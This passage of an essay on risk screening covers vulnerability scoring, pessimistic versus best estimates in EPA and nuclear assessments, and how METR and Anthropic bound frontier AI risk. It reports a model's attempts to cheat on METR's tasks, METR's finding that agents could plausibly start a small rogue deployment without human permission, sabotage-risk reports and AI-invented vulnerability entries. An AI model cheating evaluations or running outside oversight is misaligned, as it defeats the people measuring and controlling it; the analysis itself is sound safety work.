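According to *The DREAD Pirates* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the problem was that nobody had defined the difference between a 6 and a 7. Engineers rated the same flaw differently, and near the cutoff a single point could decide whether anyone fixed it. This also invited haggling. Shostack's 2019 mailing-list post, *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, describes how somebody would notice that a threat was just over the cutoff and ask to lower its discoverability from 7 to 6. Such requests were hard to refuse because the scores had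 no definitions.

Discoverability caused a further problem because its rating could change even when the software hadn't, and engineers tended to underestimate how easily outsiders would find flaws in their own product. Suppose a threat rates 9 for damage, 7 for each of the next three categories and 1 for discoverability, because the engineers think nobody will find it. Its average is 6.2, so the team leaves it alone. If a researcher then publishes the flaw, discoverability becomes 10 and the average rises to 8.

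Microsoft already had separate rules for flaws that outsiders reported, and the two rankings repeatedly conflicted. It switched to a *bug bar*, which specifies in advance which kinds of flaw a team must fix. This removes most of the guesswork about what an attacker will notice. An organisation that scores AI risks could similarly assume that people will find every weakness in its agent.

### When minor flaws combine

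A team that rates each flaw separately can miss what an attacker could do by combining several. Paktiti, in *Gadget chains*, describes a flaw in Axios, widely used software for sending web requests. Combined with a flaw in another component, it could have let an attacker steal the credentials for a company's cloud account. Ordinary scanning tools rate components in isolation, so they would not have flagged the combination. The attack failed because Node.js, the system that runs such software, rejects certain characters in web requests.

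Some flaws are useful to attackers mainly as a first step. An advisory from OSV (2025), a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a flaw in the website tool Craft CMS that let a stranger place code in a file at a known location on the server. The advisory rates the flaw moderate, which is reasonable if nothing ever runs that file. But an attacker with a second flaw that makes the server run the file could take much more control.

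Checking every combination of flaws is rarely practical. A system with 100 minor flaws has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Accidental hazards can also coincide, but an attacker can search for a combination that works and then use it repeatedly.

The refund agent could have the same kind of problem. Suppose it sometimes reveals another customer's order number and also accepts an order number as proof of identity. An assessor might rate both as minor, yet together they would let a stranger get a customer's address. If the retailer had dropped the first weakness from its list, nobody would have connected it to the second.

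### More flaws than anyone can study

The number of known flaws was growing quickly even before AI became good at finding them. NIST (2026) reports that submissions to the public catalogue rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the total for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. It adds that since April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly release.

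NIST used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every entry in its vulnerability database. It did this for nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, a record, but at that pace it would cover less than half of those published in 2026. Since 15 April it has analysed only flaws that meet certain criteria, and it gives the others its lowest priority. It also moved its older backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST concedes that its criteria may miss flaws with a high impact, and it lets users request a review by email.

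Many of the new flaws may never matter. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reported in July that attackers had used very few of the flaws AI had found. Some entries are not real. In *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, Constantin (2026) reported that a security company examined 55 entries from one source and found that AI had invented 54 of them. One entry still had a severity score of 10.

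But attacks are increasing too. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Google analysis in which exploitations grew by almost 100%. More false alarms and more real attacks both make a good ranking more valuable. The test by Martinuz and Ceravolo covers flaws published before April 2026, so it cannot show how well either score works during the latest surge.

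### Does a long queue drop risks anyway?

If 100 flaws arrive each week and a team can fix 40, the lowest-ranked ones may never be fixed. Keeping them on the list leaves them as open to attack as dropping them would. Even flaws that attackers are known to have exploited often go unfixed. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites a Verizon report that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the government's catalogue of exploited ones, down from 38% the year before.

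Ranking every risk can be worse than openly screening some out if staff never reach the end of the list. Nuclear engineers choose their screening criterion in advance and record why each dropped hazard falls below it. With an endless list, the cutoff is wherever staff run out of time, so it rises whenever more work arrives, and nobody has decided that the risks below it are tolerable.

Defenders of ranking can reply that a queue should come with time limits. The June 2026 directive gives agencies three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of its criteria. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* reports that other flaws have limits of two weeks or two months, and that the least serious can wait for the next scheduled upgrade. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade.

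For that 60%, the limit's effectiveness depends on the upgrade schedule. Deadlines also need enforcement. An earlier directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise them for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day limit.

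Automatic re-ranking helps with flaws that become dangerous later. Because EPSS updates its probabilities every day, a flaw at the bottom of the queue can rise without anyone reviewing it. However, the model relies partly on signs that attackers are interested, which may come too late for the first victims. A retailer could re-rank the weaknesses of its refund agent whenever refunds rise unexpectedly or another shop reports a new trick.

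Baseline protections are the most convincing part of the reply because they work even when the ranking is wrong. The check in Node.js stopped the Axios attack without anyone having to predict that combination of flaws. The retailer's refund cap would limit the loss from a weakness in the queue that nobody had yet examined.

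## The case for best estimates instead of pessimistic ones

Most of the methods described so far deliberately build some pessimism into their figures. Critics object that this leads people to study and control the wrong risks. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), the Harvard policy scholars Nichols and Zeckhauser made this argument about how US agencies estimated cancer risks. The EPA had just issued guidelines that aimed for a "plausible upper bound" instead of a best estimate, and its senior officials usually saw only the upper figure.

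Suppose substance A causes twice as many cancers as substance B, but analysts overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. If the true risks are 2 for A and 1 for B, the estimates will be 4 for A and 10 for B. A regulator who trusts these estimates will restrict B first. If the two are rival pesticides, farmers will then use more of A, and cancers will increase.

If analysts overstated every risk by the same factor, the ranking of risks would not change. Nichols and Zeckhauser give several reasons why the overstatement varies. The EPA based its estimates on the most sensitive animal tested, so a substance could look worse just because laboratories had tested it on more species. Pessimistic assumptions can also inflate an estimate more when less is known about the risk. In the debate over car air bags, people considered estimates far apart if they differed by a factor of two, while estimates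 for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more.

Their example closest to a screening pass is the EPA's decision in the late 1970s to give high priority to benzene from one type of chemical plant, using emission figures about five times higher than its final ones. The data are weakest at this early stage, so exaggeration tends to be greatest when an agency is deciding what to work on.

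There is less evidence that uneven pessimism has led to bad decisions. When the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol in 1985, critics warned that refiners would replace the lead with benzene. The EPA's benzene estimate was very pessimistic, while its estimate of heart disease deaths from lead covered only white men aged 40 to 59. Lead still looked far worse, with perhaps 5,000 deaths a year against fewer than four cancers from benzene at service stations, and the rule went ahead. Nichols and Zeckhauser think the agency was lucky that the gap was so wide. They also cite a review that found cancer rules tended to cost more per life saved than safety rules, but this could partly reflect greater public fear of cancer.

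### Which best estimate?

Nichols and Zeckhauser want regulators to use the expected value, the average of the possible risks with each weighted by its probability. Suppose scientists give a 90% chance that a chemical causes cancer in 1 person per 100,000 and a 10% chance that it does so in 1 per 10,000. The expected value is 1.9 per 100,000. That is about a fifth of the pessimistic figure but nearly twice the most likely one, which leaves out the 10% chance that the risk is higher.

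Choosing by the worst case can increase a person's risk. Suppose one chemical gives people a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer each year. Another is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of posing a risk of 1 in 1,000. A cautious person might avoid the second chemical, yet its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first.

The method needs probabilities that often don't exist. Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that nobody can objectively say how likely each theory about low doses is to be right, so agencies would have to collect several experts' subjective judgements. They call the full approach a goal for long-range reform. Having to collect these judgements is a serious drawback for a first pass, which organisations use to avoid that kind of work.

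### How pessimism compounds

An estimate can be extreme even if every assumption behind it looks reasonable. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an analyst doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high. For a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried only two values for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, standard practice would have been to use the highest estimate.

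*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) models a risk as the product of k independent lognormal factors, meaning that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve. All the curves have the same standard deviation, σ. A cautious analyst sets every factor at its 95th percentile.

1. On the logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645σ above its median.
2. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the estimate is 1.645kσ above the median risk.
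3. The standard deviation of the true risk grows more slowly. Variances add, so it is √k × σ.
4. Dividing one by the other puts the estimate 1.645√k standard deviations above the median.

The estimate is so high because it assumes that all the factors are bad at once, which is unlikely when they are independent. The last two columns of this table assume that the 95th percentile of each factor is five times its median.

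| Factors | Percentile of the estimate | Chance that the true risk is higher | Estimate, as a multiple of the median risk | Actual 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 125 | 16 |
| 4 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 | 625 | 25 |

An analyst who wanted 95% confidence and had four factors would get a figure 25 times higher than necessary. If each factor's 95th percentile were only twice its median, the figure would be four times higher than necessary. An analyst who picks "cautious" values by judgement knows neither the percentiles nor the spreads, so can't tell how large the safety margin is.

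The effect is weaker when factors tend to be high together, and it disappears if they always rise and fall together. Drouin and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence in reactor models. If analysts estimate the failure rates of two valves from the same data, any error in the data affects both estimates, and treating the two errors as independent makes the average risk look lower than it is.

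When uncertainty is very wide, even pessimistic estimates can understate the expected risk, which is the reverse of the critics' complaint. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix by one member of an expert committee, defends pessimistic assumptions, which the full committee had declined to endorse. It points out that a few very high values can pull the mean of a skewed distribution far above the median. If a factor is uncertain by 25 times in either direction, its mean is about as high as its 95th percentile. With still wider uncertainty the mean is higher, so an analyst who uses 95th percentiles throughout will underestimate the expected risk, and by more with each extra factor. But this applies only to extreme uncertainty. For the factors in the table, the mean is just 1.6 times the median, well below the 95th percentile.

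### Fire models at nuclear plants

Many nuclear risk analysts also want realistic estimates. The NRC's 1995 policy statement, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities*, calls for analyses to be "as realistic as practicable". Since then, the argument has been mostly about fire. At 20 reactors whose owners applied to use newer, risk-based fire rules, fire made up about 70% of the estimated core damage frequency on average. If those fire estimates are inflated, they are drawing attention away from other hazards.

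Saunders and Burns (2014), in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, calculated the core damage frequency from fire in three ways at each of three US plants. For an "upper bound" they followed the standard guidance strictly. For a "nominal" estimate they added later refinements, not all of which the NRC had accepted. For a "lower bound" they also replaced other assumptions that they considered pessimistic. The upper bounds exceeded the whole-plant limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. The nominal estimates were all below that limit, and some were less than half the upper bounds. The lower bounds were as little as about a tenth of the upper bounds.

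The effect of each assumption varied greatly between plants.

| Change to the model | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat different types of electrical cabinet separately | −65% | −8% | −12% |
| Assume that the crew can stop a fire from growing | −64% | −1% | −4% |
| Assume that cabinet fires give off less heat | −69% | −72% | −34% |
| Assume that staff make no more errors in a fire than in other accidents | −46% | −13% | −13% |

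The order of the risks changed too. At one plant, a fire in materials brought in temporarily made up about 5% of the upper bound but 40% of the lower bound. If the plant's total fell tenfold, the frequency of that scenario hardly changed, and it looked minor in the upper bound only because the other estimates were inflated. An owner who relied on the upper bound might have spent money protecting the wrong part of the plant.

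The lower bounds are not necessarily closer to the truth. Saunders and Burns worked for an engineering consultancy, and some of their changes look optimistic, such as removing every scenario in which smoke or heat drives operators out of the control room. They also report that the standard guidance, though pessimistic overall, included an optimistic allowance that halved the chance of certain circuit faults, and that tests had shown this allowance to be unjustified.

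In *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism*, Siu, Coyne and colleagues at the NRC compared such estimates with experience. Because no US fire has ever damaged a reactor core, they used near misses, weighting each by the chance that it could have led to core damage. The result depended almost entirely on whether they counted a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Including it gave a risk slightly higher than the plants' own estimates, while excluding it gave a much lower one. They thought the lower figure was probably closer to current conditions because plants had improved their fire protection since the fire. They found "mild support" for the view that fire models are conservative but could not confidently say by how much.

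Drouin and colleagues allow pessimistic screening in their guidance but agree that uneven pessimism causes problems. Models of fires, external hazards and shutdown periods tend to be more pessimistic than models of ordinary equipment failures. Combining the results from all these models can hide the real contributors to a plant's risk, and using them to rank equipment can put the wrong items first. Drouin and colleagues therefore want decision-makers to see the result for each hazard as well as the total.

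### Safer reactors that need more study

A pessimistic estimate can also stop being useful when the criterion becomes stricter. The NRC advises plant owners to adjust the usual limit for external hazards, 10⁻⁶ per year, to the plant's own risk. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor has an estimated core damage frequency from internal failures of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year. Fiely and colleagues put the criterion for such designs at about 10⁻⁸ per year.

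Simple estimates that were good enough for older plants then fail, including the meteorite estimate of 6.15 × 10⁻⁸ per year. For solar storms, Fiely and colleagues add the risk from storms stronger than that of March 1989 to the risk from flares larger than any on record. Astronomers have seen no such flare in 400 years, which a standard statistical rule counts as half an event, or one in 800 years. The total risk is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per year, twice the criterion. More counting won't help much with events this rare, so a better estimate would probably need a physical model of how the Sun produces them.

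The stricter criterion has some logic behind it. If the meteorite figure were accurate, meteorites would add about 15% to the AP1000's risk from internal failures, which is hardly negligible. But the owner of a safer reactor has to do more work to dismiss the same meteorites. Fiely and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- *Base the criterion on the risk from all hazards.* The AP1000's total is 2.2 in a million per year, and 1% of that is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The solar storm estimate would be almost exactly on the new limit, and the meteorite estimate would still be three times too high.
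- *Stop refining estimates for events that would destroy any plant, whatever its design.* Engineers can learn nothing from them about how to improve the reactor.
- *Drop events so destructive that damage to the reactor would hardly add to the harm.* Examples are meteorites more than 1.5 kilometres across and the eruption of a supervolcano within 60 miles. Without the largest meteorites, the total would still be about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

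Only the proposal to stop refining estimates for unsurvivable events would clearly spare engineers the meteorite study. Under it, engineers would study a risk further only if the results could change what anyone does, whatever the size of the risk. An organisation with too few AI evaluators could use the same test, since a deep evaluation is wasted if every possible result would lead to the same decision. But the test is easy to abuse. Even if no design could survive an eruption, more study could still matter, because a regulator could ask for the plant to be built somewhere else.

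### If the estimate is used only to drop risks

Defenders of pessimistic screening can accept most of these criticisms, because an estimate used only to drop a risk doesn't need to be accurate as long as it is high enough. Compounding pessimistic assumptions makes it less likely that a serious risk will be dropped. Siu and colleagues accept that the figures for fire scenarios dropped this way may be unrealistic.

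Drouin and colleagues give a clear example of harmless pessimism. Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is 3 in 100,000 per year, the highest acceptable value is 5 in 100,000, and analysts disagree about how often a certain valve fails. They can assume it always fails. If the recalculated frequency stays below 5 in 100,000, their disagreement cannot by itself push the plant over the limit, so they don't need to resolve it. The assumption would mislead them only if they later used the same figure to rank the valve against other equipment.

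Adding pessimistic estimates does less harm than ranking risks by them. Cogliano (1997), in *Plausible Upper Bounds*, examined four cases in which analysts had added the upper bounds for several carcinogens. As the number of chemicals grew, the true total became less likely to be as high as the sum, but the sum did not become misleading. Addition does not compound errors as multiplication does, so if each estimate is three times too high, the total is also three times too high.

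This defence works as long as the organisation can study every risk that the screen passes on. Suppose it lists 100 risks, the screen drops 60, and its evaluators have time for 10 of the other 40. They have only the pessimistic figures to choose by. The pessimistic loss for the retailer's refund agent was £100,000 a day, though the true loss might be £300. Suppose the retailer also has a delivery agent that sends parcels to wrong addresses, and good records put this loss at about £12,000 a day and no more than £15,000. Both risks exceed the £10,000 criterion. An evaluator who starts with the larger figure will study refunds first and may never get to the parcels, which might cost 40 times as much.

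The critics are therefore right that pessimistic estimates are a poor way to rank risks for study, even if they are wrong to object to using them for screening. One solution is to use the pessimistic figures only to drop risks, then make a rough best estimate for each remaining risk and rank by that. The retailer would need 40 best estimates instead of 100. It might still study the poorly understood refund risk before the larger, more familiar parcel risk, because it could learn a great deal about refunds and already knows most of what it needs about parcels from its records.

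Using best estimates for the screen itself is riskier. Suppose the median estimate of a loss is £5,000 a day and the 95th percentile is £25,000. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the expected loss is about £8,000, so the retailer would drop the risk under a £10,000 criterion, even though the true figure has about a one in four chance of being above £10,000. Nichols and Zeckhauser might accept this, since they think decisions should depend on expected harm. If large losses are especially damaging, they would give those losses more weight in the decision without changing the estimate.

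The retailer could do that by lowering the criterion to £1,000. This keeps the risks in their proper order, but it allows the same tenfold margin for a loss known to within 10% as for one that could be a hundred times larger than expected. To fit the margin to each risk, the assessor would have to work out how uncertain each estimate is, which takes much of the effort a first pass is supposed to save.

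## The case that AI risks have no provable upper bound

To choose a safety margin, an assessor needs some idea of how wrong an estimate could be. Some AI evaluators doubt that anyone has such an idea for the most advanced systems. If they are right, nobody can show that a pessimistic estimate U is above the true risk R, so an organisation cannot safely clear a significant system on a first pass alone. It would have to evaluate each one in depth and write out the argument that the risk is acceptable, so that others could challenge it.

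### Why a test score is not a bound

A nuclear engineer can work out whether an explosion will break a wall because engineers know how strong concrete is. AI evaluators have no such calculation to link a test score to harm. If a model solves 30% of the tasks in a hacking test, the damage it could do still depends on how many people use it for attacks, how skilled they are, what defences they meet and how quickly somebody notices. The test measures none of these. If an evaluator assumed the worst about all of them, almost any capable model would fail the screen.

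A general-purpose model also has too many uses to list. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that this makes the model's overall risk intractable to evaluate. An upper bound on the harm a model can do in a customer chat does not apply when an engineer uses the same model to write software for a water pump.

A model's failure on a test is also weak evidence that it lacks an ability, since someone with better prompts or tools might get it to succeed. After testing o1-preview in 2024, for example, METR reported that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities. In January 2025, it reported no strong evidence of dangerous abilities in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but said that the limits of its testing prevented it from setting robust bounds on what the models could do.

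### How METR's upper bounds widened

METR's best-known measure is a model's *time horizon*. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The set must include some tasks that the model cannot do, because those failures set the estimate's upper bound.

In November 2025, when METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it still tried to bound what the company's models might be able to do over the next six months. It relied on experience with earlier systems and on the fairly steady trend in time horizons, so the bound would hold only as long as the trend did.

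By early 2026, models were solving too many of the hard tasks for METR to measure their abilities precisely. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cheating made the problem worse in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat (R&D World gives the three results).

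| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software work and could not fully automate AI research, so it must have relied largely on other evidence.

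A pessimistic assessor would take the highest figure and send the model to deep evaluation, but the same rule would send every other leading model there too.

Harder tasks would lower the upper end for a while. But METR would need 3,200 hours of specialists' work to time two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, and the tasks might be too easy for models by the time they were ready. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

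METR still tries to bound AI risk, but it now does so by studying AI agents inside companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR had access to the companies' best internal models and some private information. The report concludes that the agents could plausibly start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this conclusion as bounding the risk without the caveats that METR's earlier projects had needed.

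METR's position is therefore milder than the claim that no bound is possible. METR can defend a bound after a long investigation, but not based on a test score. That bound limits the risk only if the company actually investigates. It may also go out of date quickly, because METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The Belgian estimate for falling satellites, by contrast, stays valid until the amount of debris changes.

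### Can methods from nuclear power be adapted?

Khlaaf also objected more generally to borrowing risk methods designed for hardware. A pump wears out, and engineers can count how often similar pumps fail. Software instead fails when an input reaches a flaw in its design, and it can fail again whenever somebody repeats that input, so its failure rate depends on who supplies the inputs.

Khlaaf proposes defining the conditions in which a system will operate, an idea from self-driving cars, and assessing its risks within those conditions. This makes a screening pass possible in some cases. The retailer cannot bound everything that the model behind its refund agent could do, but it can list the agent's tools and enforce limits on them. A developer that sells the same model to the public has much less control over where the model will operate.

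Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues are more optimistic about probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear engineers' main tool, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In their method, an assessor lists features of the AI system, such as its abilities, knowledge and what it has access to, then traces how each could lead to harm in society. The assessor assigns each path to bands for likelihood and severity, and records the evidence and assumptions. A report card combines the results.

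This answers part of Khlaaf's objection, because an assessor can use bands without knowing a failure rate for every component. The assessor must also consider whole paths to harm instead of a few convenient tests. But the bands still depend on judgement, and without records of similar accidents, an assessor cannot show that the top of a band is above the true value. The method is therefore more useful for organising a deep evaluation than for skipping one.

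### Anthropic's move from tests to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was close to a conventional screen. It relied on tests chosen in advance and a safety buffer meant to cover a sixfold scale-up of a model. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024, explaining that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. From then on, its staff had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each dangerous threshold.

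In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which were stricter than those earlier models had needed. It applied them because it could not rule out that the model could seriously help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones, though it had not established that the model could do so. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after failing to rule out such help to novices.

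These decisions went further than a screening pass, which would only have sent the risk for more study. Anthropic acted as though R itself were above the criterion. This makes sense when a safeguard is easy to adopt, like the retailer's refund cap, but it is harder to do when the safeguard is very demanding, such as security against the best-resourced governments.

The next threshold that proved hard to assess was the ability to do all the work of a junior AI researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of Anthropic's automated tests by February 2026, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do the job. They said no, and Anthropic (2026) decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. But it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the model's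 sabotage risk so that it would not depend on that judgement alone. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), a practice run from October 2025, had rated the risk from the company's deployed models as very low but not fully negligible.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the thresholds part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry. At each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that it has contained the risk. Anthropic said it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It also no longer wanted to commit to those safeguards regardless of what its competitors did, because if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace.

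Anthropic promised regular *Risk Reports* instead. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, requires one every three to six months. Each must describe how models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their capabilities and tendencies, the protections in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, draws on experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, as well as behavioral tests, to make its case on sabotage.

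### The first pass that remains

Anthropic still sorts models before it assesses them. It publishes Risk Reports on a schedule and does not have to produce one for each release. Between reports, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires Anthropic to publish a separate analysis of a new public model only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one for a model used only inside the company if it decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It then has 30 days to publish.

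Anthropic does not put a number on "significantly", although version 2.2 had a fourfold trigger. Small improvements should still add up, as under that version, but the first pass requires a realistic judgement of how much better a model is, not a pessimistic one. Staff have to make that judgement when the tests no longer measure the best models well.

The depth of the argument can also vary. Anthropic accepts that when sabotage by a misaligned model first becomes plausible, the argument against that risk may be fairly simple and depend mostly on what the model cannot do. It expects more kinds of evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. It also wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work and to let one analysis cover a broad category of models. Even people who want a full argument for every significant system need a quick way to identify those systems.

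### Too few experts

If every system gets a full assessment, experts may have too little time to do any of them well. Anthropic found that its first policy, which required an assessment every three months, led its teams to repeat evaluations instead of improving them. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting good results from a model, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. Anthropic thought the effect on safety was minimal, but extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

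Outside evaluators are even scarcer. METR warns on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that it may measure some models late and skip others because its capacity is limited. It has also moved towards fewer, deeper studies. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on particular models or groups of models for 2025 but only two for 2026, along with two large risk assessment exercises. For the first exercise, one researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic just to test the software that monitors its agents.

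METR proposes assessing a company periodically instead of each model at release, so that one study can cover several models. It considers this much more promising for risks from misalignment, which can arise while a company is using a model internally. This approach suits a handful of leading developers, but it would not help a retailer with 30 agents from different suppliers, or a regulator responsible for thousands of such firms. They would have to leave some systems unexamined, whether or not they stated a criterion for choosing which.

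### Whether a report binds anyone

A long report can also be less binding than a threshold. Under version 2, a model that crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds needed the corresponding safeguards. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the same risk anyway. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap public goals, not "hard commitments".

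Some firm promises remain. For example, if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead over its competitors, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Outside such cases, it could report a serious risk and continue development, as long as it explained why.

Thresholds are not as firm as they look, either, because somebody has to define them. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4, Anthropic will consider it met in either of two cases:

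- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research, and further acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic means twice the rate of progress, not twice the productivity of its researchers. If models normally improve in a year as much as they would from a ninefold scale-up, doubling the rate would make a year's progress equivalent to an 81-fold scale-up.

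The July revision settled a disputed case. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because progress might stay level instead of accelerating. The distinction is reasonable, but the company was refining the definition of a threshold that it might soon reach.

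A stated threshold at least gave outsiders something definite to dispute. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

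In early November, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, based on the public version of METR's findings. They could disagree this precisely only because Anthropic had written down what would count as meeting the threshold.

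### What outside reviewers could check

An argued assessment is safer than a screen only if the argument is good, and the first such assessment had serious gaps. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, but METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

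METR concluded that the report, a deep evaluation, did not adequately support its conclusion. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Without METR's review, readers might have taken the report's length as a sign that its reasoning was strong.

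Anthropic must seek a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not done so for the August report and urged it to do so next time. He also found it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the main threats it assesses, and complained that the company concedes several objections without changing its conclusions.

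Anthropic has sought some reviews anyway, on varying terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR's evaluators had much deeper access for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Outsiders have to take much of this assessment on trust, whereas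 they can redo the Belgian satellite calculation in a minute.

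## Do estimates called conservative turn out to be so?

People can sometimes check afterwards whether an estimate was high enough, even when nobody could prove it in advance. For example, a scientist can sample a stream to test a regulator's prediction of how much pesticide would reach it, and an engineer can compare the highest wave predicted at a power plant with the waves that actually hit it. Most of these checks concern chemicals, because laboratories can measure them in water and air, while reactor accidents are too rare to count.

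Whether a conservative estimate has failed depends on what it was meant to be. A single higher measurement refutes an upper bound. Estimates set at the 90th percentile should be too low about one time in ten, so they fail only if measurements exceed them more often than that.

### Pesticides in streams

Before European regulators approve a pesticide, they predict how much of it will reach nearby water. They usually have no field data, so they use a set of models called FOCUS, which has four steps:

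1. Step 1 assumes that an extreme load of pesticide enters a still ditch 30 cm deep.
2. Step 2 allows for repeated spraying, the breakdown of the pesticide, the crop and the region.
3. Step 3 simulates spray drift, runoff and drainage in ten "realistic worst-case" landscapes, each with its own soil, slope and weather.
4. Step 4 adds protective measures, such as a strip beside the water where farmers may not spray.

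A product that fails an early step can still pass a later one. FOCUS claimed that the highest prediction from the ten landscapes would be at or above the 90th percentile of real concentrations.

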